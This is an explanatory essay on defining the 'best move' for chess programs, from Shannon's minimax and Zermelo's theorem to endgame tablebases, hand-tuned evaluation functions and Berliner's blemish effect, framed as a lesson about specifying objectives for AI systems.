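# Defining the "best move" in chess for a computer, and what it shows about giving AI systems objectives

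## What a chess program has to be told

A chess program takes a position and returns a move, usually by giving numbers to positions and preferring the moves that lead to high ones. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the numbers. The rules of chess determine who has won a finished game, but they don't give a score for an unfinished one, and strong players, who judge such positions all the time, cannot fully explain how they do it. Programmers have worked on this problem since the late 1940s, so chess is an early and well-documented case of people writing down an objective for a machine. Designers of AI systems now face the same task in settings that are less well defined.

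### The game

Two players, White and Black, take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and White starts. A piece that lands on a square holding an enemy piece captures it and takes it off the board. Players call the rows ranks and the columns files.

| Piece | Number per side | How it moves | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1 | one square in any direction | none |
| Queen | 1 | any distance along a rank, file or diagonal | 9 |
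| Rook | 2 | any distance along a rank or file | 5 |
| Bishop | 2 | any distance along a diagonal | 3 |
| Knight | 2 | an L-shaped jump | 3 |
| Pawn | 8 | one square forward, or two on its first move; captures diagonally | 1 |

A king under attack is in check, and its player has to end the attack on the next move. The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines the objective in its *Laws of Chess* as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. This is checkmate, and it ends the game. The winner scores 1 point and the loser 0.

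In a draw, each player gets half a point. The players can agree to a draw. A player who has no legal move but is not in check is in stalemate, which is a draw however many pieces the other side has left. The game is also a draw if neither side could possibly give checkmate, and a player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time or when each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move.

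The values in the table are a rule of thumb and are not part of the Laws. This version comes from Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that the side with the larger total has the better position, other things being equal, and he put an exclamation mark after "equal". His paper also contains a four-move game that shows why that condition matters. White pushes two pawns near the king, which opens a diagonal towards it. Black moves a pawn to let the queen out, then brings the queen to the far end of that diagonal and gives checkmate. Neither side has captured anything, so White has lost even though the table still gives both players 39 points of material.

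A *position* includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether each side may still castle (a joint move of king and rook that a player forfeits by moving either piece earlier). It also includes whether the special pawn capture called en passant is available and how many moves have been played since the last capture or pawn move. Two boards that look identical can therefore be different positions. A *ply* is one move by one side. Chess players often count a White move and the Black reply together as one move, so when Shannon writes of looking two moves deep, he means four plies.

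### Ratings

Players and programs alike get their measure of strength from the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It rests on the *expected score*, the average result if a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, writes out Elo's formula. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

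The expected score depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. In FIDE's rating regulations (2023), a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.92. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 10 for a player who has reached 2400, so a player rated 2500 who draws with one rated 2300 loses 10 × (0.76 − 0.5), or 2.6 points.

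An expected score does not show how often the players draw. Milvang fitted a model to 7,674,837 tournament games and found that draws rose from 22% of games at an average player rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400. White's advantage from moving first rose too, from 19 rating points to 36. When a 2500 player had White against a 2300 player, White won 69.3% of the games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for an expected score of about 0.78. FIDE's table, which ignores colour, gives 0.76.

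A rating summarizes a program's results. It can show that one program beats another more often than not, but it doesn't show which moves were good.

### The tree of moves and replies

White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. Black then has twenty replies, so there are 400 possible combinations of first moves and replies. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position later in the game, which makes roughly a thousand combinations of one move and one reply. Programmers picture these possibilities as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply is a further branch from there.

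Suppose a program has an *evaluation function*, a rule that gives any position a number without looking further ahead. High numbers favour White and low numbers favour Black. The simplest way for White to use it would be to evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move with the highest number. This fails in an exchange of queens. After White takes the black queen, the evaluation puts White a queen ahead, but Black takes back on the next move.

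So the program has to look at the replies as well, and here it needs an assumption about which reply Black will choose. Shannon assumed the one that is worst for White. The method that follows from this is *minimax*, and he explained it with a small tree in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Call White's moves A, B and C. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the tree:

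1. Evaluate all nine positions that can arise after a White move and a Black reply.
2. For each White move, keep only the lowest of its three numbers, because Black will pick that reply. Shannon's figures are +1 for A, −7 for B and −6 for C.
3. Play the White move whose kept number is highest. That is A, with +1.

Minimax discards six of the nine numbers. If one of the replies to B had led to a position worth +50, B would still count as −7, since Black would have no reason to play that reply. A program that averaged over the replies might well choose B. Minimax assumes that Black will not make the mistake of playing the +50 reply, or more exactly, that Black judges positions by the same evaluation function as White and wants the opposite result.

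If f is the evaluation function, i is a move for White and j is a reply by Black, White plays the i that maximizes min_j f(i, j). Looking four plies ahead adds another max and another min, giving max min max min f. The order of these operations matters because the players take turns, each knowing the other's last move.

### Goal, estimate and search

The "best move" in a chess position can mean three different things, and most of the confusion about chess programs comes from treating them as one.

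The *goal* is the result of the game, scored as 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. The Laws of Chess define it, so two players who evaluate a position differently will still agree on whether it is checkmate.

The *estimate* is the evaluation function, which scores how promising an unfinished game looks. Hsu (2025) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that a program needs one because it usually cannot search to the end of the game and has to judge the position where the search stops. Counting material is an estimate, and so is any more refined version of it. Shannon acknowledged that such evaluation principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that each probably has a counterexample.

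The *search* is the procedure that turns estimates into a move. It determines which branches to follow, how far to follow them, and how to combine the numbers at the ends. Minimax is a search procedure whose only chess content is the list of legal moves. It would find the move that scores best under a bad evaluation function just as reliably as under a good one.

A programmer can change each part without changing the others. Shannon pointed out that adjusting the numbers in the evaluation function alters the machine's style of play. If the function penalizes weak pawns heavily, for example, the machine plays a slow, positional game. The programmer could also make the machine stronger or weaker by changing the search depth. Either change may lead the machine to choose a different move from the same position, even though the goal of the game is the same.

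The better a program's estimate of a position, the less it has to search. Shannon's example was Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A short calculation on the pile sizes, written in binary, shows with certainty whether the player to move is winning. With such an evaluation function, a machine needs to look only one ply ahead to play perfectly, and engineers had already built one that did. No such function is known for chess, and Shannon thought one probably never would be. A chess program therefore has to use an imperfect estimate and search ahead to make up for some of its errors.

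### Why Shannon chose chess

Shannon conceded that a chess machine was perhaps of no practical importance, but he wanted the solution to "act as a wedge" for other problems. His examples included designing electrical filters and switching circuits, routing telephone calls, manipulating mathematical symbols, translating between languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrating a melody, and making logical deductions. He thought these problems all called for something like judgement and for trial and error, whereas ordinary computing followed a fixed procedure. Their solutions also varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

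Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The problem is "sharply defined", both in the moves it allows and in its final goal of checkmate. It is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People generally believe that playing well requires thinking, so a successful machine would force them either to accept that a machine can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Finally, a game proceeds in separate steps, which suits a digital computer.

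Chess has a sharply defined goal, unlike many of the other tasks on Shannon's list. Nobody has a rule for deciding when a translation is finished and correct, or when a melody is well orchestrated. By choosing chess, Shannon avoided the problem of defining success, but he still had to find a way to judge how well a game was going before it ended. In 1949 he also built a small machine out of electrical relays. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it could handle up to six pieces and took ten to fifteen seconds to reply to a move.

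In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing, working on the same problem, wrote a set of rules for choosing a move with his friend David Champernowne. No computer could run the rules yet, so Turing worked through them with pencil and paper. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes a 1952 game in which this "paper machine" lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie. Turing had arrived at the rules by introspection, and in *Chess* he called the result "a caricature of my own play". When the software company ChessBase programmed the rules in 2004, the program opened by pushing the king's pawn one square, where Turing had pushed it two. Its programmer, Mathias Feist, concluded that Turing had never really calculated the shorter push, because Turing, as a chess player, could see that it made no sense.

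### The puzzle

Any chess program contains a routine that lists the legal moves and another that detects check. Given those, the heart of the goal fits in one line, written here for the side to move:

`if no legal moves: result = loss if in check, else draw`

The remaining kinds of draw take a few more lines of code. A programmer could have written all of this in 1950, and it would still be correct today.

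Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program first released in 2008, for years estimated how good a position was with an evaluation function that people had written by hand. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, a set of university course notes, reproduces the top level of the function's middlegame part. It adds up ten terms, including material, the squares the pieces stand on, pawn formation, mobility, threats and king safety, and in most cases an eleventh. Each term calls another function, and Cafiero remarks that much depends on the coefficients.

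The psychiatrist Eliot Slater wrote in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) that a skilled player's concepts are "both subtle and complex", and that a programmer would have to reduce them to their simplest form. Chess players could already say exactly what counts as a win, but it took decades of work to give a computer a good account of which positions are winning.

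## Defining the best move exactly from the rules

The rules of chess determine the result of a finished game, and that is enough to define the best move in an unfinished one. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, asked whether one could mathematically define the value of a position, and the best move in it, without relying on psychological ideas such as the "perfect player". *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) translates his paper and traces how later writers interpreted it.

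Every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, although most of Zermelo's paper is about how long a win takes. He argued that a player in a winning position never needs more moves than the game has positions. A longer win would pass through some position twice, and the player could have continued the first time as he did the second. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that the opponent might not reply in the same way both times. László Kalmár repaired the proof soon afterwards and stated the three classes in their modern form.

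The usual proof today works backwards from the end of the game, a method that game theorists call backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker could not find it in Zermelo's paper. It seems to appear first in the 1944 book on game theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Shannon cites. Let V(P) be the game-theoretic value of a position P, written as +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Then:

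1. If the game is over at P, V(P) is the result.
2. If White is to move, V(P) is the highest value among the positions White can move to.
3. If Black is to move, V(P) is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

This is minimax carried to the end of every line, using the actual results of games where Shannon's program had to use estimates. The calculation is finite because every game ends. The fifty-move rule stops a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the players can only make a limited number of captures and pawn moves.

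A best move is then any move that preserves the value. No move can raise it, because V(P) is already the best value the player to move can reach. So a player in a drawn position has no move that forces a win, and can win only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Shannon called the theorem, for practical purposes, an existence theorem, and he gave an example of how little such a theorem can help a player. If the rules allowed a player to pass, White could be sure of at least a draw. White would play a winning first move if there was one, and otherwise pass. Black would then face the same position with the colours reversed, and so would have no winning move either. This proves something about the value of the starting position without identifying a good move. The argument fails for real chess, where a player has to move even when every move does harm.

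### Nim has a formula

In Nim, each move takes matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find the value of a position, write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is lost. Otherwise that player is winning. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the numbers are:

```
3 = 011
4 = 100
5 = 101
```

The columns contain 2, 1 and 2 ones. The middle count is odd, so the player to move wins by taking two matches from the pile of 3. That leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, with an even count in every column.

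A move changes one pile, and therefore at least one binary digit, so any move from an all-even position leaves at least one count odd. From any other position, some move makes all the counts even. The finished game, with no matches left, is all even, and the player to move there has lost. The formula therefore gives the same answer as backward induction without requiring a search to the end of the game.

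A few chess endings also have simple rules for choosing moves. Shannon mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914. It played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate whatever its human opponent did. Shannon thought the rules of chess were too arbitrary and complicated to allow such a simple method for the whole game.

### The size of chess

Without a formula, a computer has to work through the possible lines of play. Shannon estimated about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and assumed a game of 40 such pairs, which gives 1,000 to the power of 40, or 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The calculation actually gives about 10^106 years, so his figure was an understatement.

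Many variations pass through the same positions, so a machine could save work by storing each position once with its best move. Shannon considered such a "dictionary" and estimated its size at 64!/(32!(8!)²(2!)⁶), or roughly 10^43 entries. The formula counts the ways of placing all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable. Kryukov, in *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames*, points out errors in both directions. The formula includes impossible arrangements, such as pawns on the first rank, and it leaves out every position that follows a capture or a promotion. (A pawn that reaches the far side of the board promotes, which means that its player replaces it with a queen, rook, bishop or knight.)

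The best modern estimate of the number of legal chess positions is 4.79 × 10^44, give or take 0.04 × 10^44, with 95% confidence. Tromp's *On the number of chess positions* reports how he and Peter Österlund reached it. They took a million random candidates from a larger set and, for each one, found either a legal game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. They found that 56,011 of the candidates were legal and estimated the total from that proportion.

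Most of these positions look nothing like ordinary chess. The mathematician Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal positions are possible without promotion. Nearly all of Tromp's positions must therefore contain promoted pieces, often in combinations that no serious game would produce. But even a table of 10^37 positions would be far too large to compute or store.

### Every winning move ties

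A program with the exact value of every position would never throw away a win or a draw, but in many positions it would still have to choose among several moves that are equally good by this definition. The exact value has only three levels, so mate on the next move and a win that takes a hundred moves both count as +1.

Shannon illustrated this with two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B. After they draw for colours and look at the pieces, either one of them resigns, or Mr. A offers a draw and Mr. B accepts. They make no moves because both already know the result. Ordinary players distinguish an easy win with an extra queen from a very difficult one with an extra pawn, so Shannon thought an approximate evaluation should have a more or less continuous range.

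A program that merely preserves the value of a won position will win eventually if the position includes the fifty-move counter. As the counter rises, aimless moves stop being winning moves, and the program has to capture something, push a pawn or give mate in time. Without a counter or a rule against repetition, it can move from one won position to another forever without giving checkmate.

Zermelo's paper has no such stopping rules, and he treated an endless game as a draw. He dealt with the difficulty by counting as "correct" only continuations that win in the fewest moves, so a player who delays a certain win is playing incorrectly. This is a sensible preference, but it isn't part of the result of the game, since a player scores one point whether mate takes ten moves or ninety.

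### Endgame tablebases

For positions with few pieces, programmers have built Shannon's dictionary. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, together with its exact value and usually a distance to the win. The program that makes it works backwards from checkmate:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position marked lost.
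3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position marked won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the smaller tables first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but replaces a pawn with another type of piece, so they also need the tables for the new sets of pieces.

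With a tablebase, anyone can check the judgement of strong players against the exact answer. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could hold the draw on move 66 only by putting his bishop in the corner. According to Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement on the free chess site Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a tablebase now confirms it. Here the exact definition gives a single best move. Where several moves preserve a win, programs choose between them by distance, and Lichess describes three ways to measure it:

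| Measure | Counts the moves until | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| Depth to mate (DTM) | checkmate | the quickest mate, even if it breaks the fifty-move limit |
| Depth to conversion (DTC) | checkmate, or a capture or promotion that keeps the win | moves towards simpler won endings, much as people do |
| Depth to zeroing under the fifty-move rule (DTZ50) | checkmate, or a capture or pawn move that keeps the win | wins inside the fifty-move limit where possible, sometimes with odd-looking moves |

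"Zeroing" refers to the fifty-move counter, which goes back to zero after a capture or a pawn move.

### When the measures disagree

Each measure leads to a win unless the fifty-move rule produces a draw first, but the best move can differ greatly between measures. In *DTM50*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Nordlandia quotes an example. Players name the files a to h from White's left and number the ranks from White's side. White has a king on a6, a queen on d2 and knights on a1 and h4. Black has a king on c8 and a pawn on h5, and it is White's turn.

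A beginner would find the win. White moves the king to b6, Black has only one legal reply, and the queen gives checkmate on d8. But a program that minimizes DTZ50 moves the queen to d8 immediately, where the black king has to take it. White can still force checkmate with two knights against a pawn, but not until move 85.

| White's first move | Plies after it until a capture, pawn move or mate | Move on which White mates |
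|---|---|---|
| King to b6 | 2 | 2 |
| Queen to d8 | 1 | 85 |

The program gives away its queen because the capture resets the counter one ply sooner than the checkmate would end the game. The table is correct, since both moves preserve the win and the queen sacrifice has the shorter distance by the measure in use. This measure helps keep a win within the fifty-move limit, but a program that follows it alone plays absurdly when the limit is no threat.

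The fifty-move rule matters more in other endings. Tamplin and Haworth found that with two knights against a pawn, White sometimes needs 82 moves to reach the next capture or pawn move, but Black can claim a draw after 50. Tables that ignore the rule list such a position as a win, while DTZ50 tables count only wins that a player can complete under the rule.

FIDE has changed the rule in response to such discoveries. In 1988 it allowed 75 moves for six kinds of ending, including this one, and in 1992 it withdrew the exceptions. A position of this kind that needed 60 moves was therefore a win in 1990 and a draw in 1993. The exact value is objective only once somebody has fixed the rules, including those that limit how long games can go on.

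The programmer Ronald de Man created the Syzygy endgame tables, which use a five-valued scale that Haworth describes in *Chess Endgame News*. Besides wins, draws and losses, the scale has separate values for positions that are draws under the fifty-move rule but would be won or lost without it.

Resetting the counter as soon as possible isn't always safe either. An early pawn move can shorten the current stage and leave too much to do in the next one. Guy Haworth discusses a queen-and-pawn against queen position from a 1980 game in Biel between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn. If both sides had followed the plain distance to the next capture or pawn move, without allowing for the fifty-move limit in later stages, the game could have ended in a draw claim. Following the distance to conversion seems to avoid this.

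The best move can also depend on the number already on the counter. *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule* (Huntington and Haworth, 2015) tabulates the distance to mate for different values of the counter. When the counter is close to the limit, the player with the advantage may have to delay mate to make a capture or a pawn move.

Stockfish's developers also had to choose a preference of this kind. According to its documentation, Stockfish since version 16 has reported a score of 200.00 when it enters a position that a tablebase lists as won. It subtracts 0.01 for each ply needed to reach such a position, so a score of 199.50 means that the program has found a forced route of 50 plies. The 200 represents the exact value, and the subtraction makes the program choose a shorter route into the tables.

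None of these distances measures how hard a position is for an opponent who makes mistakes. In *Shortest legal mate*, a forum thread, Haworth lists combinations of up to five measures and adds that even the most elaborate would not maximize the chance of beating such an opponent.

### How far the tables reach in 2026

Tablebases cover essentially all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece Syzygy set in 2018. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced it as the first free tablebase of that size. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal seven-piece positions, and the compressed tables take up 18.4 terabytes.

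Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred, to about 3.8 × 10^16. The endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky worked with Lichess on tables for part of this set, the positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless there is a capture first, so Bourzutschky could skip most of the other eight-piece tables that a full calculation would need. The tables fill 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in practice.

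*Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that Lichess announced these tables in February 2026, and cites a position where White needs 584 moves to win. The fifty-move rule would make that position a draw in a real game.

A complete eight-piece set is still some way off. In May 2026, Ronald de Man (syzygy on TalkChess) reported in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that he had written a program that could in principle produce one on ordinary hardware. He had made two of the 2,520 tables. One covers a king and six knights against a lone king. The other covers a king and four knights against a king and two rooks. It took under six hours to make, but its repeated pieces make it about 48 times smaller than the largest tables.

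De Man expects the full eight-piece set to need between 1.5 and 2 petabytes, and he doesn't think anyone will finish it before the end of 2030. Storage has become the main obstacle as the calculation has become more practical, and he asked who would want to host that much data. Eight-piece positions are only about one in 10^28 of all legal chess positions. Since a game begins with 32 pieces, a program has to play most of it without an exact value to look up.

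## Writing the evaluation by hand

For positions that no tablebase covers, a program needs an estimate, and for most of the history of computer chess programmers wrote the formula for it by hand. The programmer lists what strong players look for in a position and turns each item into a *feature*, a property that a computer can count. The programmer then gives each feature a *weight*, the number of points that one unit of it adds or takes away. The estimate is the sum of these points.

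### From advice to a formula

Shannon noticed that most chess maxims are claims about which positions are good. Besides the piece values, he listed the maxims that rooks belong on open files (files with no pawns), that the player with more freedom to move has the better game, and that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. He also listed three kinds of weak pawn. A doubled pawn shares its file with another pawn of its own colour. An isolated pawn has no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring file. A backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbours and cannot safely catch up.

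From this advice he built an evaluation function. With Δ for White's count minus Black's, it is:

```
score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP
       − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI)
       + 0.1ΔM + ...
```

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and M stands for mobility, the number of legal moves. The score is measured in pawns. The dots stand for the many other terms Shannon thought a real program should include.

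Both players keep their kings throughout a game, so the first term is normally zero. Shannon included it so that the program would treat checkmate as the loss of a king, and he remarked that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. A player who promoted all eight pawns to queens would have at most 103 points in other pieces, so 200 is large enough. The formula therefore represents the actual goal of the game as a piece with a very high value.

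In an example position with equal material, White has one isolated pawn and 34 legal moves. Black has two doubled pawns, one isolated pawn and 26 legal moves.

| Feature | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | equal | equal | 0 | | 0 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Backward pawns | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
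| Legal moves | 34 | 26 | +8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | | | +1.8 |

White's advantage is worth nearly two extra pawns, although neither side has captured more than the other.

Even this small sum depends on decisions the chess maxims don't settle. If two pawns on one file count as a single doubled pawn, the total falls to +1.3. Only one player is to move, so the program has to count the other player's moves as if it were that player's turn. Shannon didn't define a backward pawn, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* gives his formula with S as the number of blocked pawns. That is a different feature, because a pawn with an enemy piece directly in front of it is blocked whether or not it has fallen behind its neighbours.

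Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates. An appendix to his paper gives a longer list of features without weights, including knights on advanced squares, rooks on the seventh rank, attacks on the squares next to the king, and pieces that cannot move freely because they have to guard something. He thought these weights were open to debate and should be settled by experiment.

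### How many moves is a pawn worth?

The weights also determine how much of one feature the program will trade for another. At 0.1 per legal move, ten legal moves are worth a pawn. If White gives up a pawn and gains eleven legal moves, with nothing else changed, the score rises by 0.1 (−1 + 1.1). A program using this formula will therefore make the sacrifice unless it finds a higher-scoring move.

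Strong players sometimes give up a pawn for freer play, so the trade can be reasonable. But the evaluation gives each move the same value in every position, so eleven aimless queen moves count as much as eleven moves by pieces closing in on the enemy king.

Eliot Slater tried to find out what mobility was worth in practice. For *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* he collected master games from tournaments and matches and gave each kind of position a value based on results:

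value = (w − b) / (w + d + b)

Here w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins that followed from positions of that kind. An extra pawn at move 20 had a value of +0.27 when White held it and −0.21 when Black did. But one player or the other had won material by then in only 98 of 350 games. A program that counted only material would have had no basis for choosing between moves for most of the opening and early middlegame.

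Slater therefore looked at 380 games in which material was still level at move 20. He compared the results with M, a measure of White's advantage in legal moves on a scale from −1 to +1. The points lay close to a straight line:

value = 0.086 + 1.658 M

With equal mobility, White still had a small advantage of 0.086. The slope can be roughly compared with Shannon's weight. The scale suggests that M is the difference in legal moves divided by the total. If so, and if each player has about 30 moves, the average value of a pawn in Slater's games (0.24) corresponds to an advantage of nearly nine moves, compared with Shannon's guess of ten.

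An accurate average can still be a poor guide to a single game. Slater sorted games into wins, draws and losses by their mobility at move 20 and counted the errors in points. Random sorting would give 89 points of error per hundred games, which is consistent with counting two points for mistaking a win for a loss and one point for any other mistake. Mobility alone reduced the error to 63 points, and mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Some of the remaining error came from the players' mistakes, which Slater estimated at nearly 40 points per hundred games, using world champion Alexander Alekhine's notes on tournament games. Even a perfect evaluation at move 20 would have got many results wrong, because players later threw away wins and draws.

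Slater concluded that a program might play a "strategically tolerable" game by maximizing the difference in mobility, once it had dealt with immediate tactics. His statistics give limited support for this, because the masters in his sample chose their moves for many reasons, and greater mobility tended to come with good play. A program that maximizes mobility can raise it in other ways, such as by bringing the queen out early, and so reach positions that were rare in the games he studied.

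### Other things are seldom equal

Shannon's maxims hold "other things being equal", but a weighted sum applies them in every position. His formula subtracts half a pawn for an isolated pawn whether the opponent has two rooks to attack it with or none. Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, compared this with pricing an orange at two apples. The price may be right on average, but is badly wrong when oranges are plentiful and apples are scarce.

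One remedy is to add terms for combinations of features. Lai (2015) explains in *Giraffe* that Stockfish gave a player with both bishops a bonus on top of their separate values, because the two work well together. But there are many possible combinations. Slater counted fifteen features in Shannon's list. These form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, each of which could need its own weight.

Features also overlap. A rook on an open file usually has more legal moves, so a function with separate terms for open files and mobility counts the same advantage twice. The Chessprogramming wiki warns that hidden dependencies of this kind make an evaluation function hard to maintain. If the programmer raises the mobility weight, the function also scores rooks on open files higher, whether or not the programmer intended it.

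Slater proposed using fewer features. He measured control of space by counting the squares in the opponent's half of the board that a player could deny to the opponent for at least one move. This count had a correlation of 0.83 with mobility, and he called the two concepts nearly identical. He thought mobility might also replace all of Shannon's separate terms for well-placed pieces.

Stockfish's programmers instead made mobility more complicated. In the version Lai describes, a piece got no credit for squares that a less valuable enemy piece controlled. A queen can legally move to a square guarded by an enemy knight, for example, but the move is usually bad. Each type of piece also had its own set of mobility bonuses. These refinements deal with some of the useless moves that Shannon's count includes, but they required the programmers to choose many more numbers.

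Some chess ideas have no agreed way of being counted. A side has the *initiative* when it is making threats and the other side has to respond. Slater wrote that the initiative nearly always belongs to the player with more mobility, but he reported no measurement of the initiative, although he had reported one of space. To measure it, he would first have needed a definition that strong players accepted. He complained that chess authors had not defined "combination" very precisely either, and suggested that it meant exchanging one sort of advantage for another.

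### Asking the masters

If the maxims are too crude, a programmer can ask strong players for better rules. Researchers call this *knowledge elicitation*. Masters can often put a number on a feature. In *Backgammon AI*, a programmer recalls that chess masters can agree that a certain attack is worth, say, two pawns. But he had no way to reproduce their judgement. He expected to need an enormous and perhaps impossible number of rules to specify when a feature is good and how good it is.

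In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess masters positions and asked them to choose a move while describing their analysis aloud. Shannon cited one result, in which a master examined sixteen lines of play, between one and nine plies long, and considered 44 positions in all. This gives a programmer a good idea of how selectively a master looks ahead, but it helps much less with the evaluation, because a count of positions doesn't show why the master preferred some of them.

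Chess books have a similar limitation. Shannon pointed out that they are written for people, who can apply the general idea from one or two examples to new cases. A computer needs an exact description of the situation with every exception included. A master who says that a knight is strong in the centre leaves out most of what he knows about when it isn't, and he may not be able to list the exceptions until he sees positions where the rule fails.

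Lai notes that in endgames with fewer than about six pieces, researchers can often find fairly simple rules for playing well, and that many have used programs to derive these rules from examples. These methods have not carried over to the opening and middlegame, where no simple rules exist. He sees the same problem in deciding which moves deserve attention. People learn to do this from thousands of games, using complex rules with many exceptions, and nobody had managed to write those rules down in a form that works in all situations.

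### The blemish effect

In Shannon's maxim, an exposed king is a weakness only until the endgame, when few pieces are left to attack it and it becomes useful in the centre. He recommended separate programs for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame, since each has different aims.

That leaves the problem of deciding where one phase ends and the next begins. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into this problem in both chess and backgammon. Backgammon suited his research because a program has to rely almost entirely on its evaluation. There are 21 different rolls of the dice and about 20 ways to play each, so looking ahead takes a lot of computation. Berliner divided backgammon positions into classes and gave each class its own function. He reported in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG* (1977) that this improved the play but caused trouble at the edges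 between classes.

Suppose a programmer values a king in the corner at +0.5 pawns in the middlegame and −0.5 in the endgame, and has the endgame begin when the pieces on both sides, excluding kings and pawns, are worth less than 20 points in total. White's king is in the corner, and each side has a rook, a bishop and a knight, for a total of 22 points. If the players exchange rooks, the total drops to 12, and the value of White's king falls at once by a whole pawn.

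The position itself hasn't changed that much, but a program playing White will now avoid the exchange if doing so lowers its score by less than a pawn. It might accept an isolated pawn, or move its rook to a worse square. Black can often force the exchange a few moves later, and then White has both the worse position and the endgame it was trying to avoid. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) gives a chess position of this type. White moves the rook away to prevent an exchange, which makes Black's rook stronger and only delays the endgame.

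Berliner gave the name *blemish effect* to what happens when an evaluation function has a sudden step and the program can influence which side it is on. The program crosses the step as soon as it can if the score is better on the other side, and puts off crossing if the score is worse. He compared this to the horizon effect, in which a program delays a loss past the limit of its search, but the blemish effect is caused by the evaluation function.

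His remedy was to remove the step. In the example, let s be the value of the remaining pieces divided by 62, their total at the start of the game. The corner king can then be worth

0.5 × s − 0.5 × (1 − s) = s − 0.5

This gives +0.5 with all the pieces on the board and −0.5 with none. Exchanging rooks changes s from 22/62 to 12/62, so the king's value falls from about −0.15 to −0.31. White loses 0.16 of a pawn instead of the whole pawn it lost under the old formula, so it has little reason to damage its position to keep the rooks on. Chess programmers now call this method tapered evaluation.

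The data do not determine the curve between the two ends. Berliner acknowledged this, and he found that the curve's exact shape did not seem to matter much as long as small changes on the board made small changes in the score.

Besides smoothness, Berliner wanted features to affect one another. The obvious way is to multiply them, but the product can become so large that the program pursues it and neglects everything else. Multiplication can also create a terrible way to improve the score. Berliner's example was a formula for suffering, S = I × D, where I is the intensity of pain and D is how long it lasts. A person told to reduce S will try to reduce the pain, but a program that can change D may recommend ending the patient's life, because that makes the product zero. Berliner called this a *suicide construction*, and observed that a program may choose it even when another term in the formula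 gives a high value to staying alive.

He therefore multiplied each feature by an *application coefficient*, a quantity that changes only slowly from move to move, such as the stage of the game or how far ahead the winning side is. When even slow change was risky, he fixed the quantity at its value in the current position, so the program could not raise its score by planning to change it. In the pain example, the program would have to treat the patient's remaining lifespan as fixed.

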